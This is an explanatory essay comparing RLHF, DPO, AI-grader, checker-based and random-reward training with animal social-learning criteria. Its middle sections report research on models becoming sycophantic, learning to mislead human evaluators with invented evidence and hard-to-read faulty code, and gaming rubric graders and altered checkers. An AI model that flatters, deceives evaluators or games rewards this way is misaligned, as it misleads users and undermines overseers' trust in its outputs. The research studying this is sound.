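average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to an answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and both averages are over answers the policy writes. The second average, called the KL divergence, is zero if the policy has not changed and grows as it drifts away. The number β sets how heavily drift counts against it. Developers include this penalty because the reward model has learned only from answers that raters compared, and may give high scores to strange answers that no rater would like.

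For example, suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a blunt answer or a polite one, the reward model scores them 0 and 1, and β is 1. A policy that changes nothing gets 0.5. One that is always polite gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69, or 0.31. The best policy is polite 73% of the time and gets 0.62. If β were 0.5, the best policy would be polite 88% of the time.

### A backflip that nobody could demonstrate

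Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks, not language models. They showed that a practical number of human comparisons could train large neural networks. In their best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips. The researchers did the rating themselves, watching pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and choosing the better one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

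"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a method for tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. One example was teaching Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. Hopper had no one to copy, because nobody has a body like that. Its training resembled Skinner's shaping, except that the rater chose the better of two clips and did not have to decide when to raise the standard. A clumsy half-turn might win against a clip of Hopper falling over, but it would lose once Hopper could do better.

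Raters also improved on the official reward in some tasks. In Enduro, a racing game, a program rarely passes another car by chance, so it has little to learn from at first. Human raters tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and a program trained on their choices outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score. In another task, researchers asked raters to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright. The robot learned faster from these raters than from a simulated rater that always chose the clip with the higher official reward.

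The raters had to keep rating as the programs learned. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

*Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) also taught a simulated hopper to backflip, using a video of a backflip together with human ratings. It compared this method with learning from preferences alone, allowing each method 350 human judgments. People judge the attempts in both cases, but by the performer criterion only the learner with a video to follow learns socially.

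### How developers use ratings now

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF was central to the success of ChatGPT but is now one of several methods that developers apply after a model's initial training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then learns from example questions and answers (supervised fine-tuning), and only then learns from preferences.

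Developers also vary the last stage. Some train the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, some use AI graders instead of people, and many add tasks that a computer can check. Human raters still matter a great deal. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, write that tens of thousands of people work rating models' outputs.

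A chatbot has already learned a lot from people by the time raters see its answers. People wrote most of the text it learned to predict, so that learning is social even by the performer criterion. Whether the ratings add more social learning is a separate question.

### Two learners in one procedure

No one who proposed the criteria has classified RLHF, so what follows applies their wording to a new case. The criteria also refer to animals or "individuals", so applying them here assumes that a language model can take the learner's place.

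Under the interaction criterion, the policy learns socially. It has no direct contact with raters, but Heyes's definition includes the products of other animals, and a reward model is at least a product of its raters. A reward model fits the definition better than a lever box, which preserves only a rule that its builder chose. The reward model preserves information about how people judged particular answers, much as a scent mark shows that a rat has fed somewhere.

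The reward model is also a learner, and it is easier to classify than the policy. It learns to judge answers as the raters do. Because the raters made these judgments first, the reward model is a social learner even by the performer criterion. The policy is not a social learner by that criterion, because the policy itself writes all the answers that earn its reward.

This arrangement resembles the possible chain in cowbirds, in which a female acquires a preference from older males and then rewards a young male's song. The reward model acquires its preferences from people and then rewards the policy's answers, and neither it nor the female needs to produce the behavior it rewards.

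What the policy acquires from the raters depends on what they had learned, if it acquires anything from them. Suppose they grew up learning to apologise before refusing a request, and they prefer answers that do so. If the policy then apologises more often, and keeps doing so after training, it does so partly because of what the raters had learned earlier. Raters who had learned to refuse bluntly might have trained it to be blunt. This effect of the raters' learning on the policy meets Hoppitt and Laland's definition of transmission, with rating as the "other behavior associated with" the trait.

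Skills are different because raters cannot transmit a skill they have not acquired, and no rater had learned to do a backflip with Hopper's body. Likewise, someone who cannot write a sonnet may still recognize the better of two, and a model trained on such choices may write better sonnets. The rater's taste has influenced the model, but the skill did not come from the rater. Much of it probably came from poets whose work the model had learned to predict.

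| Test | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction criterion | Social | Social |
| Performer criterion | Social | Not social |
| Transmission criterion | Transmitted, if raters had learned the preferences | Transmitted for habits that raters had learned, but not for skills they lack |
| Exclusion of teaching | Depends on whether rating is teaching | Depends on whether rating is teaching |
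| Passage of information | Yes, about what raters prefer | Yes, but no more than the reward model received |

The policy would learn the same things from a machine that gave the same scores as the raters. As with the dog's handler and the automatic feeder, this doesn't show that the policy got nothing from people.

### Whether paid raters are teaching

Paid raters clearly meet only the third of Caro and Hauser's conditions for teaching, that the teacher's behaviour helps the learner learn. Hopper would have been very unlikely to start doing repeated backflips without its raters.

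The first condition is that the teacher changes its behaviour only when a naive learner is present. Raters compare answers because a model needs training, which seems close enough to meet this condition. But they may be comparing answers that the model wrote days earlier, and may not know whether their judgments will train a model or only test one.

The second condition is that the teacher loses something by teaching, or at least gains no immediate benefit. Raters get paid whether or not the model learns anything, so they seem to fail this condition, as the female cowbird probably does. But schoolteachers are paid too, and it would be strange to say they don't teach. The company that employs the raters fits the condition better, because it pays for the ratings now and benefits only if the model improves.

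Hoppitt and colleagues would also ask what the behaviour is for. In RLHF the purpose is obvious, because developers set up the comparisons for a model to learn from. The company and its raters together are therefore probably teaching, even if an individual rater is only thinking about finishing a shift. The model's learning would then be neither social nor asocial, as those terms are used in Heyes's 2012 footnote.

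Many chatbots let users mark an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and a user who gives a thumbs down may only be expressing annoyance. If a developer trains on these marks, that user helps train the model without meaning to, like someone who feeds a begging dog at dinner. Heyes's usage could then classify two identical judgments differently because one came from a paid rater and the other from an irritated user.

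### How much information a comparison carries

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, the information in a reply to a yes-or-no question when both replies are equally likely. So 50,000 comparisons carry at most 50,000 bits, or about 6 kilobytes, which is roughly what a computer uses to store a thousand words of plain English.

The real amount is smaller, because many choices are partly predictable. If the reward model gives answer A a 73% chance of winning, the rater's choice supplies 0.84 bits on average. If the model gives A a 95% chance, the choice supplies less than 0.3 bits on average. Some of this information is noise, such as a rater's mistake.

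The raters in Christiano and colleagues' experiments could also reply that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. These extra options raise the limit to two bits per comparison, because there are four possible replies. The 900 comparisons used to train the backflip therefore carried at most 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes.

The raters' comparisons gave Hopper 225 bytes of information, too little to describe how to move its joints through a backflip. Hopper discovered the movements by trying them in a simulator that responded to everything it did, and the comparisons only indicated which results to pursue. In a variation on Enduro, the program learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, or roughly 3,000 frames per comparison.

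A language model also gets most of its information from text, not from raters. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from more than 200 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), according to *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024). If raters made 50,000 comparisons, that would be more than 4 million tokens for each one. A model can learn from such text to write like a patient teacher, an angry forum user or an advertising copywriter. Raters don't have to teach it these styles. They only have to indicate which one they want, and 20 bits of information are enough to pick one option out of about a million.

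A few judgments can also affect many answers. If raters prefer clear explanations of cooking, the reward model may give high scores to clear explanations of tax law, because it is usually built from a language model that can already distinguish clear from muddled writing.

This redirection works by multiplying probabilities the starting model already had. Under the objective given earlier, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If the starting model writes a certain kind of answer once in a thousand times, the reward model scores it 5 points above the others, and β is 1, the best policy writes it about 13% of the time. An answer that the starting model would never write has a probability of zero, and it stays at zero when multiplied.

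So raters can tell a model what they want, but little about how to do it. Their comparisons also can't pass on much of their culture in detail, but they can strongly affect which parts of the culture in a model's training text the model displays.

### Whether models learn to flatter from their raters

Some of the best-known evidence that models learn their raters' tastes comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed a large set of human preferences that the AI company Anthropic had collected. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an answer's agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a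 correct one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how training can magnify this preference. If the starting model's answers that endorse the user's view tend to score higher than its other answers, training makes them more common, as it did with polite answers in the earlier example. A slight bias in the raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model if the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak.

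Checking raters against each other may not reveal bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions may share a bias. If long shifts made every rater impatient, for example, they would all mark down long answers, and their agreement would look like a sign of good quality control.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it was too flattering and agreeable. The company blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought these changes had weakened another reward signal that had been limiting flattery. Users seem to have changed the model's tone without trying to teach it anything, but OpenAI changed too much at once for outsiders to tell how much the ratings contributed.

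More recent studies suggest that preferences explain less than many researchers assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three sets of human preferences, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the difference varied in size between the sets and was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Yang and colleagues looked for the stage at which flattery appears. They tested three models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training, using three different measures of sycophancy. One measure covers advice, including whether a model reassures users when it should challenge them. On that measure, most of the increase came from the example answers:

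| Model | Percentage sycophantic after learning from text | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Across all three measures, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example answers did not always increase sycophancy either. On a test of whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects, all three models were most sycophantic before they had seen any examples.

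*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* warns against reading too much into tests like the last one. A model may change its answer because the user's claim strongly influences it, or because it did not hold the answer firmly to begin with. Later stages of training mostly affect how firmly it holds an answer.

Yang and colleagues' results are good evidence that human preferences are not the only source of flattery, and perhaps not the main one in these models. They are weaker evidence about the procedure described above, because all three models learned directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Raters' tastes could also have influenced the models earlier, if some of the example answers came from chatbots that had learned from ratings.

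Even where raters cause sycophancy, it isn't clear that they have transmitted anything to the model. A model that had picked up its raters' opinions would express them to everyone, but a sycophantic model agrees with whoever is asking. The raters may not be flatterers themselves, and their liking for agreement may be largely inborn. If so, they are like female cowbirds with an inherited song preference, and they pass on nothing they have learned when they reward agreement.

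### Learning what raters fail to notice

Models can also learn to exploit mistakes that raters don't know they make. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks and measured how often people approved of the models' answers and how often the answers were correct.

In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences from a public site for comparing chatbots. 35 evaluators, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

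The second task was to write programs. The researchers had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. They therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available. This substitute for human feedback matched people's judgments almost as closely as two people's judgments matched each other, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63.

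Training barely improved correctness on either task, but it made people approve of answers more often. They also became much more likely to accept wrong ones:

| Training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

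After training, the question-answering model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Its faulty programs could pass all the tests that evaluators wrote for them, although it had never seen those tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness does not explain the result.

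Models misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded them for being correct, so flaws in the reward probably caused the misleading behavior. The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. But the experiment shows a model can learn people's blind spots without anyone intending it.

This makes it harder to interpret how information passed from people to the models. The trained models behaved as if they had information about how people check answers, including some that the people themselves probably lacked. It reached the models through human judgments, or through tests based on what people do, so in one sense people supplied it. But a burglar who tries the windows of a house also gets information from the owner's habits, and we wouldn't normally say he learned burglary from the owner. The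 models seem to have learned about their raters in the same way, by trying things and keeping what worked.

### How other authors have classified it

Researchers who have compared RLHF with social learning disagree about how to classify it. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) considers how intelligent machines affect three parts of cultural evolution: the variation, transmission and selection of cultural traits. It puts RLHF under selection. The machine is like a student who produces many solutions, and people are like teachers who select the most suitable.

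They define social learning as learning influenced by observing another individual or its products, and contrast it with individual learning, for example by trial and error. A policy tries out answers, which might suggest that it learns individually. But they also list teaching as a way culture passes between individuals, so calling the raters teachers suggests cultural transmission. They do not discuss which reading is right. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats human preferences as selecting among machine behaviours.

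Hillier and colleagues quote the same definition of social learning almost word for word but classify RLHF as social. They use Tomasello's division of social learning into imitative, instructive and collaborative kinds. They count training on text as imitative and human feedback as instructive, like a teacher marking a sum as wrong. They call ordinary reinforcement learning "individualistic" but do not explain why the same process becomes social when a person gives the reward.

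*Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) compares RLHF to learning from another person's expertise, and contrasts it with simply imitating people. This comparison fits a doctor rating medical answers better than it fits the backflip example. A Harvard Gazette article instead likens the training to giving a dog treats and to a rat learning by trial and error in Skinner's lever box. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a middle position, describing the environment in RLHF as "partly social" because the reward comes from human judgment or a learned substitute for it.

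*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) applies the comparison with social learning only to feedback richer than a score. Its method is based on research into social and cultural learning, and its student model learns from comments in words, which can explain what went wrong in a way that a score cannot.

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) name a learning process according to who gives the reward, and call it "socialization" when humans do. In their mathematical model, copies of an agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, for example, between sending a confidential document and withholding it. The copies that take the rewarded action reproduce and the others die out. The agent also counts which action its environment has rewarded in each situation, and its behaviour gradually comes to match those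 frequencies. If people reward sending the document 80% of the time, about 80% of the copies end up sending it.

Their equations, however, include only how often each action earns a reward, not who gives it or why. An automatic scorer that rewarded the same actions equally often would produce the same agent, though its training would no longer count as socialization. Steven Hayes made much the same objection to Skinner, using an example of two rats.

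None of these works settles the classification. Most mention social learning only in passing, and none tests RLHF against the criteria that animal-behaviour researchers use. The definition that Brinkmann and Hillier share requires a learner to observe another individual or its products. The policy receives scores from a product of its raters, but neither group answers the main question of whether receiving a score counts as observing.

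## Training signals that change who answers or who rewards

In the standard procedure, the model being trained writes the answers, and people determine the reward through a reward model. Developers can change the source of either. The model can learn from answers that other models wrote, and its reward can come from an AI grader, a program that checks answers, or, as in one experiment, coin tosses.

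The table applies four of the tests to five versions of the training. Nobody who proposed the criteria discussed these cases, so the classifications again come from applying the criteria as worded.

| Who answers, and what determines the reward | Interaction criterion | Performer criterion | Transmission criterion | Passage of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner; human raters | Social | Not social | Transmitted for habits raters had learned | Yes, about what raters prefer |
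| Other models; human raters | Social | Social | Transmitted for habits that raters or the other models had learned | Yes, about what raters prefer and how to answer |
| The learner; an AI grader with written principles | Social | Not social | Transmitted for habits behind the principles or the grader's judgments | Yes, about the principles as the grader applies them |
| The learner; an automatic checker | Social, if the checker counts as a product | Not social | Transmitted only for conventions its authors had learned | Yes, about which answers pass |
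| The learner; coin tosses | Social, if the random-number program counts as a product | Not social | Not transmitted | No |

### Training directly on ranked pairs

Rated training does not need a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to adjust a language model directly from pairs of answers that people had ranked. The method, usually called DPO, has the same objective as the standard procedure, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this to recover the reward from the policy:

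r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given question. A rater's choice depends only on the gap between two scores, so the constant cancels out. What remains is a quantity to minimise, called the loss, which DPO averages over all the ranked pairs:

loss = −log σ[β log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]

Here y₁ is the answer the rater preferred and y₂ is the other. Each fraction compares an answer's probability under the model in training, π, with its probability under the starting model, π₀. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two terms into the probability that a rater would prefer y₁. The loss is small when that probability is close to 1.

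At the start of training the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1, the predicted probability is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. If β is 1, the predicted probability rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22. If β is 0.5, the same change raises the predicted probability only to 67%, so the model has to move further from its starting point to fit the rater's choice equally well.

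Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and adjusts more for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The formula does not depend on who wrote the two answers.

### Learning from other models' answers

*DCRM* (2025) distinguishes the ranked pairs developers use by who wrote the answers: both may come from the learner's own starting model, both may come from another model, or the two may come from different people or models. Sometimes nobody compares the individual answers, and developers count the one from the "stronger" model as better, which is rather like copying whoever has the best reputation.

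A model that trains on others' answers resembles an animal in Heyes's account of observational learning, which watches somebody else respond and sees what follows. The model receives another's answer together with a judgment of it. The comparison is imperfect because the model that wrote the answer may never have been rewarded for it. But the learner did not write the answer, so its learning is social by the performer criterion. It would not be social if the same raters had ranked the learner's own answers.

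The learner also sees the answers that lost, so it can learn from another's mistakes what to avoid. Hoppitt and Laland specifically wanted their definition of social learning to include this case.

DPO comes even closer to copying when the model that wrote the answers is not available as a starting point. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train the learner to imitate the preferred answers, then apply the DPO formula.

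Recent comparisons suggest that a model can gain more from its own answers than from others', even though others' answers could teach it something new. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained two models on pairs of their own answers. EuroLLM-9B came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings and aya-3B in 11 of 14. When EuroLLM-9B trained on aya-3B's answers instead, it gained at most 1.7 points over its starting scores, and often stayed level or got slightly worse. It still did better than when it imitated aya-3B's answers, so the rankings were of some use.

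*CroCo* reports the same effect whichever model supplies the answers, and concludes that the important difference is whose answers they are, not how good they are. Without that result, the effect might have been due to worse answers from Aya-3B, the smaller model.

*P²-DPO* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, arguing that DPO cannot teach a model an answer that its starting version would never give. If π₀(y₁) is close to zero, the first fraction in the formula becomes enormous, and the model stops changing as if it had already learned the pair. This argument is too strong. The fraction is 1 at the start of training however unlikely the answer is, so the model does begin to learn from it. The adjustment shrinks only after the answer has become much more likely than it was, though the answer may still be very unlikely at that point.

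Models do tend to assign lower probability to others' answers than to their own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared these probabilities for various models on 2,000 questions and found that the model's own answer was more probable in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, the other answer was more probable. The performer criterion would still classify learning from such an answer as social, though the learner might easily have written it.

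These results differ from those of Fugazza and Miklósi, whose dogs learned better after watching their owners. The dogs had to find an action they might not have tried alone, and a demonstration showed it to them. A language model can usually write an acceptable answer already, so selecting among its existing habits may improve it more than demonstrations would.

The performer criterion is also vague here. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts answers as the model's own if they come from the model in training or from a recent saved copy of it. Some developers generate a batch of these in advance and mix them with answers from elsewhere. A version from two years ago might count as another individual, though a copy saved last week hardly would, and Heyes's definition doesn't include a cutoff.

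### An AI grader with written principles

Developers can also replace the raters with a language model that judges answers by written principles. The AI company Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly in this way since 2023. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude uses a set of such principles, called a constitution, to write several kinds of training data. These include answers in line with its values and rankings of possible answers, and Anthropic can train later versions of Claude on them.

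Training on an earlier Claude's answers and training on its rankings fall into different categories under the performer criterion. A new model that learns to give answers the earlier Claude wrote is learning from another's performance, if the earlier version counts as a separate performer. When the earlier Claude ranks the new model's answers instead, the new model is learning from its own performance.

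The source is less obvious when the grader is a machine. The people who write the principles it applies are in a similar position to an exam board that writes a marking scheme and hires people to apply it. Students who learn to write essays that get high marks have learned something about what the board wants, even if they never meet anyone from it. They have also learned something about the markers, who have to decide what "a clear argument" means.

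Researchers could separate the influence of the people who write the principles from that of the grader by writing two sets of principles and training four learners, one for each pairing of a set with one of two graders. Differences that depend on the principles would come from the people who wrote them, and differences that depend on the grader would come from what the grader had learned earlier. Other developers could try this with Anthropic's principles, because Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for anyone to use for any purpose.

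When a model grades its own answers by principles that people wrote, those people also seem to be a source of its learning. Similarly, a young zebra finch judges his own attempts at singing, but his learning counts as social because the song he compares them with came from an adult.

Written principles may pass on only part of what their writers know. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analysed 12,956 grading criteria for 500 tasks. Most of the reward depended on whether an answer contained something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little depended on whether it avoided faults. It is easy to list what a good answer should include, but hard to list every way it could be bloated or subtly false. During training, models improved a lot on the criteria for content, but their results on the criteria for avoiding faults stayed flat or got worse. The people who wrote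 the criteria could presumably recognise a bloated answer. A human rater can use that knowledge without putting it into words, but a grader that relies on written criteria cannot get it from them unless someone wrote it down.

### Programs that check answers

For mathematics and programming, developers often use a reward that involves no judgment during training. A program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code on tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

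On a literal reading of Heyes's definition, a model that learns to add from an automatic checker is a social learner, even though this looks like the clearest case of asocial learning so far. The model tries things, and arithmetic determines what works, but somebody wrote the answer key, the tests and the checking program, and the definition includes learning influenced by another animal's "products".

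Under Heyes's definition, a pigeon that learns to fly around an office block is also learning socially, because the building is a product of other animals. The definition does not require a product to carry information about its maker, as a scent mark does, so the clause about products seems to exclude very little in a city.

A narrower criterion could be whether the learner would have turned out differently if other people had written the answer key. If the key is correct, it would not have, because 7 × 8 is 56 whoever writes it down. In that case, the people who wrote the key only made arithmetic available to the model.

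Real checkers are less neutral than ideal ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of their errors. In one audit of about 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and had usually been rejected because the model used a different language, layout or notation. Four versions of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all mathematically equal to the answer key. A checker might reject "0.5" because its author wrote "1/2". Even a formal proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, which may not be the statement they meant.

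Models learn these peculiarities. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers gave models arithmetic problems and altered the checker so that it also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". A model trained with the altered checker learned about the checker instead of arithmetic, and got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker.

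A harmless convention can spread in the same way. Many programs that check mathematics look for the final answer inside a box made with a typesetting command. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied four models that had trained on checked mathematics and then answered multiple-choice questions on other subjects. The models scored an average of 22.5 percentage points higher than their starting versions when the scoring programs expected a box, but only 4.0 points higher when Lyu scored the same answers with a program that also recognised answers in ordinary text. A change in where the models wrote their answers therefore accounted for 82% of the reported improvement.

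In a bigger model that was trained differently, almost none of the gain came from the format. But in the four smaller models, training seems to have made the human habit of putting answers in boxes more common. If the models do this more often because the people who built the checkers had learned to do it, the habit meets Hoppitt and Laland's definition of transmission. The arithmetic does not meet that definition, because the models would have learned the same arithmetic from any accurate checker.

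### Rewards from coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards made some models much better at mathematics. This was surprising because random rewards don't show a learner which answers are good.

They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on 500 competition problems known as MATH-500. It got 49.4% right before training. They then trained copies of it with different rewards, leaving everything else the same:

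| What earned a reward | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Other model families behaved differently. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lost 6.4 points with random rewards. The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly level with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models did improve when only wrong answers earned the reward.

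Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that already distinguished the Qwen mathematics models from the others. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote a short computer program in its reasoning and predicted the output, since it could not run the program. Its answers were much more accurate when it did this. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers that included such programs from 65% to over 90%.

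They also tested the effect of writing code directly, by making each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code before training | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Effect of the Python opening, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
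| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |

Without any training, adding one sentence to the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than two thirds as much as training with random rewards did. The same sentence made most of the other models worse, which fits the idea that training can only bring out a useful habit if the model already has one.

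### Why random rewards changed anything

The remaining question is how random rewards could favour one habit over another. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, and makes answers that score above the average more likely. When rewards are random, a good answer is as likely to score below the average as above it, so the changes should cancel out over time.

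Shao and colleagues attribute this to a slight bias in the algorithm. To keep training stable, the algorithm uses clipping, which limits how far a word's probability can rise in one round, typically to 20% above its previous value. A probability of 0.8 can then rise by 0.16, but a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Clipping could therefore gradually favour whatever the model already tended to do.

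Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the idea by comparing algorithms. Two algorithms without such features left the model's performance flat under random rewards, as theory predicts. The algorithm that Shao and colleagues had used improved the model in one run and made it worse in another that differed only in its random starting conditions. On a simple choice between two equally good options, this algorithm drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start.

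Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They calculated that its direct effect is at least 17 times smaller than that of the ordinary adjustments. This doesn't settle the question, because random adjustments largely cancel out over hundreds of steps, while a small push in a constant direction adds up. Their experiments are better evidence, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with clipping switched off and sometimes got worse with it on, roughly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had found.

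Chen and colleagues think that the strength of the model matters more. A version of Llama that had learned from a stronger model's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, before training became unstable and its performance collapsed. They explain this by calculating how much advantage correct answers lose when rewards are random. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct ones a combined advantage of 12 × (1 − 12/16), or 3, and with random rewards they lose 3 on average. If 15 are correct, they lose only 0.94. But in both cases the loss equals the whole advantage, so the calculation explains why strong models lose less from random rewards, but not why they improve.

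Memory may account for part of the gain. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. Neither model reproduced the rest of any problem published more recently. Qwen's training text evidently contained many of the test problems.

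Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies network layers through which training with spurious rewards seems to switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

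Chen and colleagues object that memory cannot be the whole explanation, because their Llama model gained, while a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the problems did not gain as much. But they report that both the model their Llama was built from and its teacher model showed signs of having seen MATH-500, so it is a poor counterexample.

Some of the gain may not have been an improvement in mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most had reported starting scores well below the official ones. A model can score badly at first because the prompt doesn't suit it or because the scoring program can't find its answers. Training then seems to teach it mathematics when it has mostly taught it the format. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*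 (2025) reports that showing Qwen2.5-Math-7B a single worked problem in its prompt, without any reward, raised its MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, a larger gain than the one from random rewards.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) combines several of these explanations. Even with random rewards, the model still receives a mathematics problem and instructions to reason step by step and present the answer in a particular way. If the model can already do these things, some of the random changes may make it do them more reliably. Two starting models trained on identical answers with identical random rewards changed by different amounts, so the outcome depends partly on the model's initial state.

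In the 2025 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues suggested that training was bringing out useful ways of reasoning. They are more cautious in the abstract of the 2026 revision, where they state that large gains can arise from random rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Finding out what the reward contributed

The coin-toss experiments show that a model can improve during rewarded training even if the reward carries no information about its answers. The improvement can come from its earlier training on text, the prompt or a quirk of the algorithm. So a model that becomes more polite after training on human ratings has not necessarily learned politeness from the raters.

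This difference does not matter under the interaction criterion, because a program that generates random numbers is a human product and it influenced the learning. It arguably even facilitated the learning, as Hoppitt and Laland require, since the scores went up. If it seems absurd to call this social learning, that is a reason to require more than the involvement of a human product. The transmission criterion more sensibly excludes this case, because a random number generator has no acquired habits to pass on. The habit of reasoning in code did come from people, but the model had already picked it up from their writing.

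The remedy is a yoked control, which Goldstein used with babbling infants. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes one with eight pairs of identical language models. One model in each pair received rewards that depended on its answers. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. The first group came to give the rewarded answer, "10", in 4,039 of 4,096 attempts, and the twins gave it in 634. Both groups also received a penalty that depended on their own answers, so the twins' choices still had some consequences, but only the first group could learn from the rewards which answer earned them.

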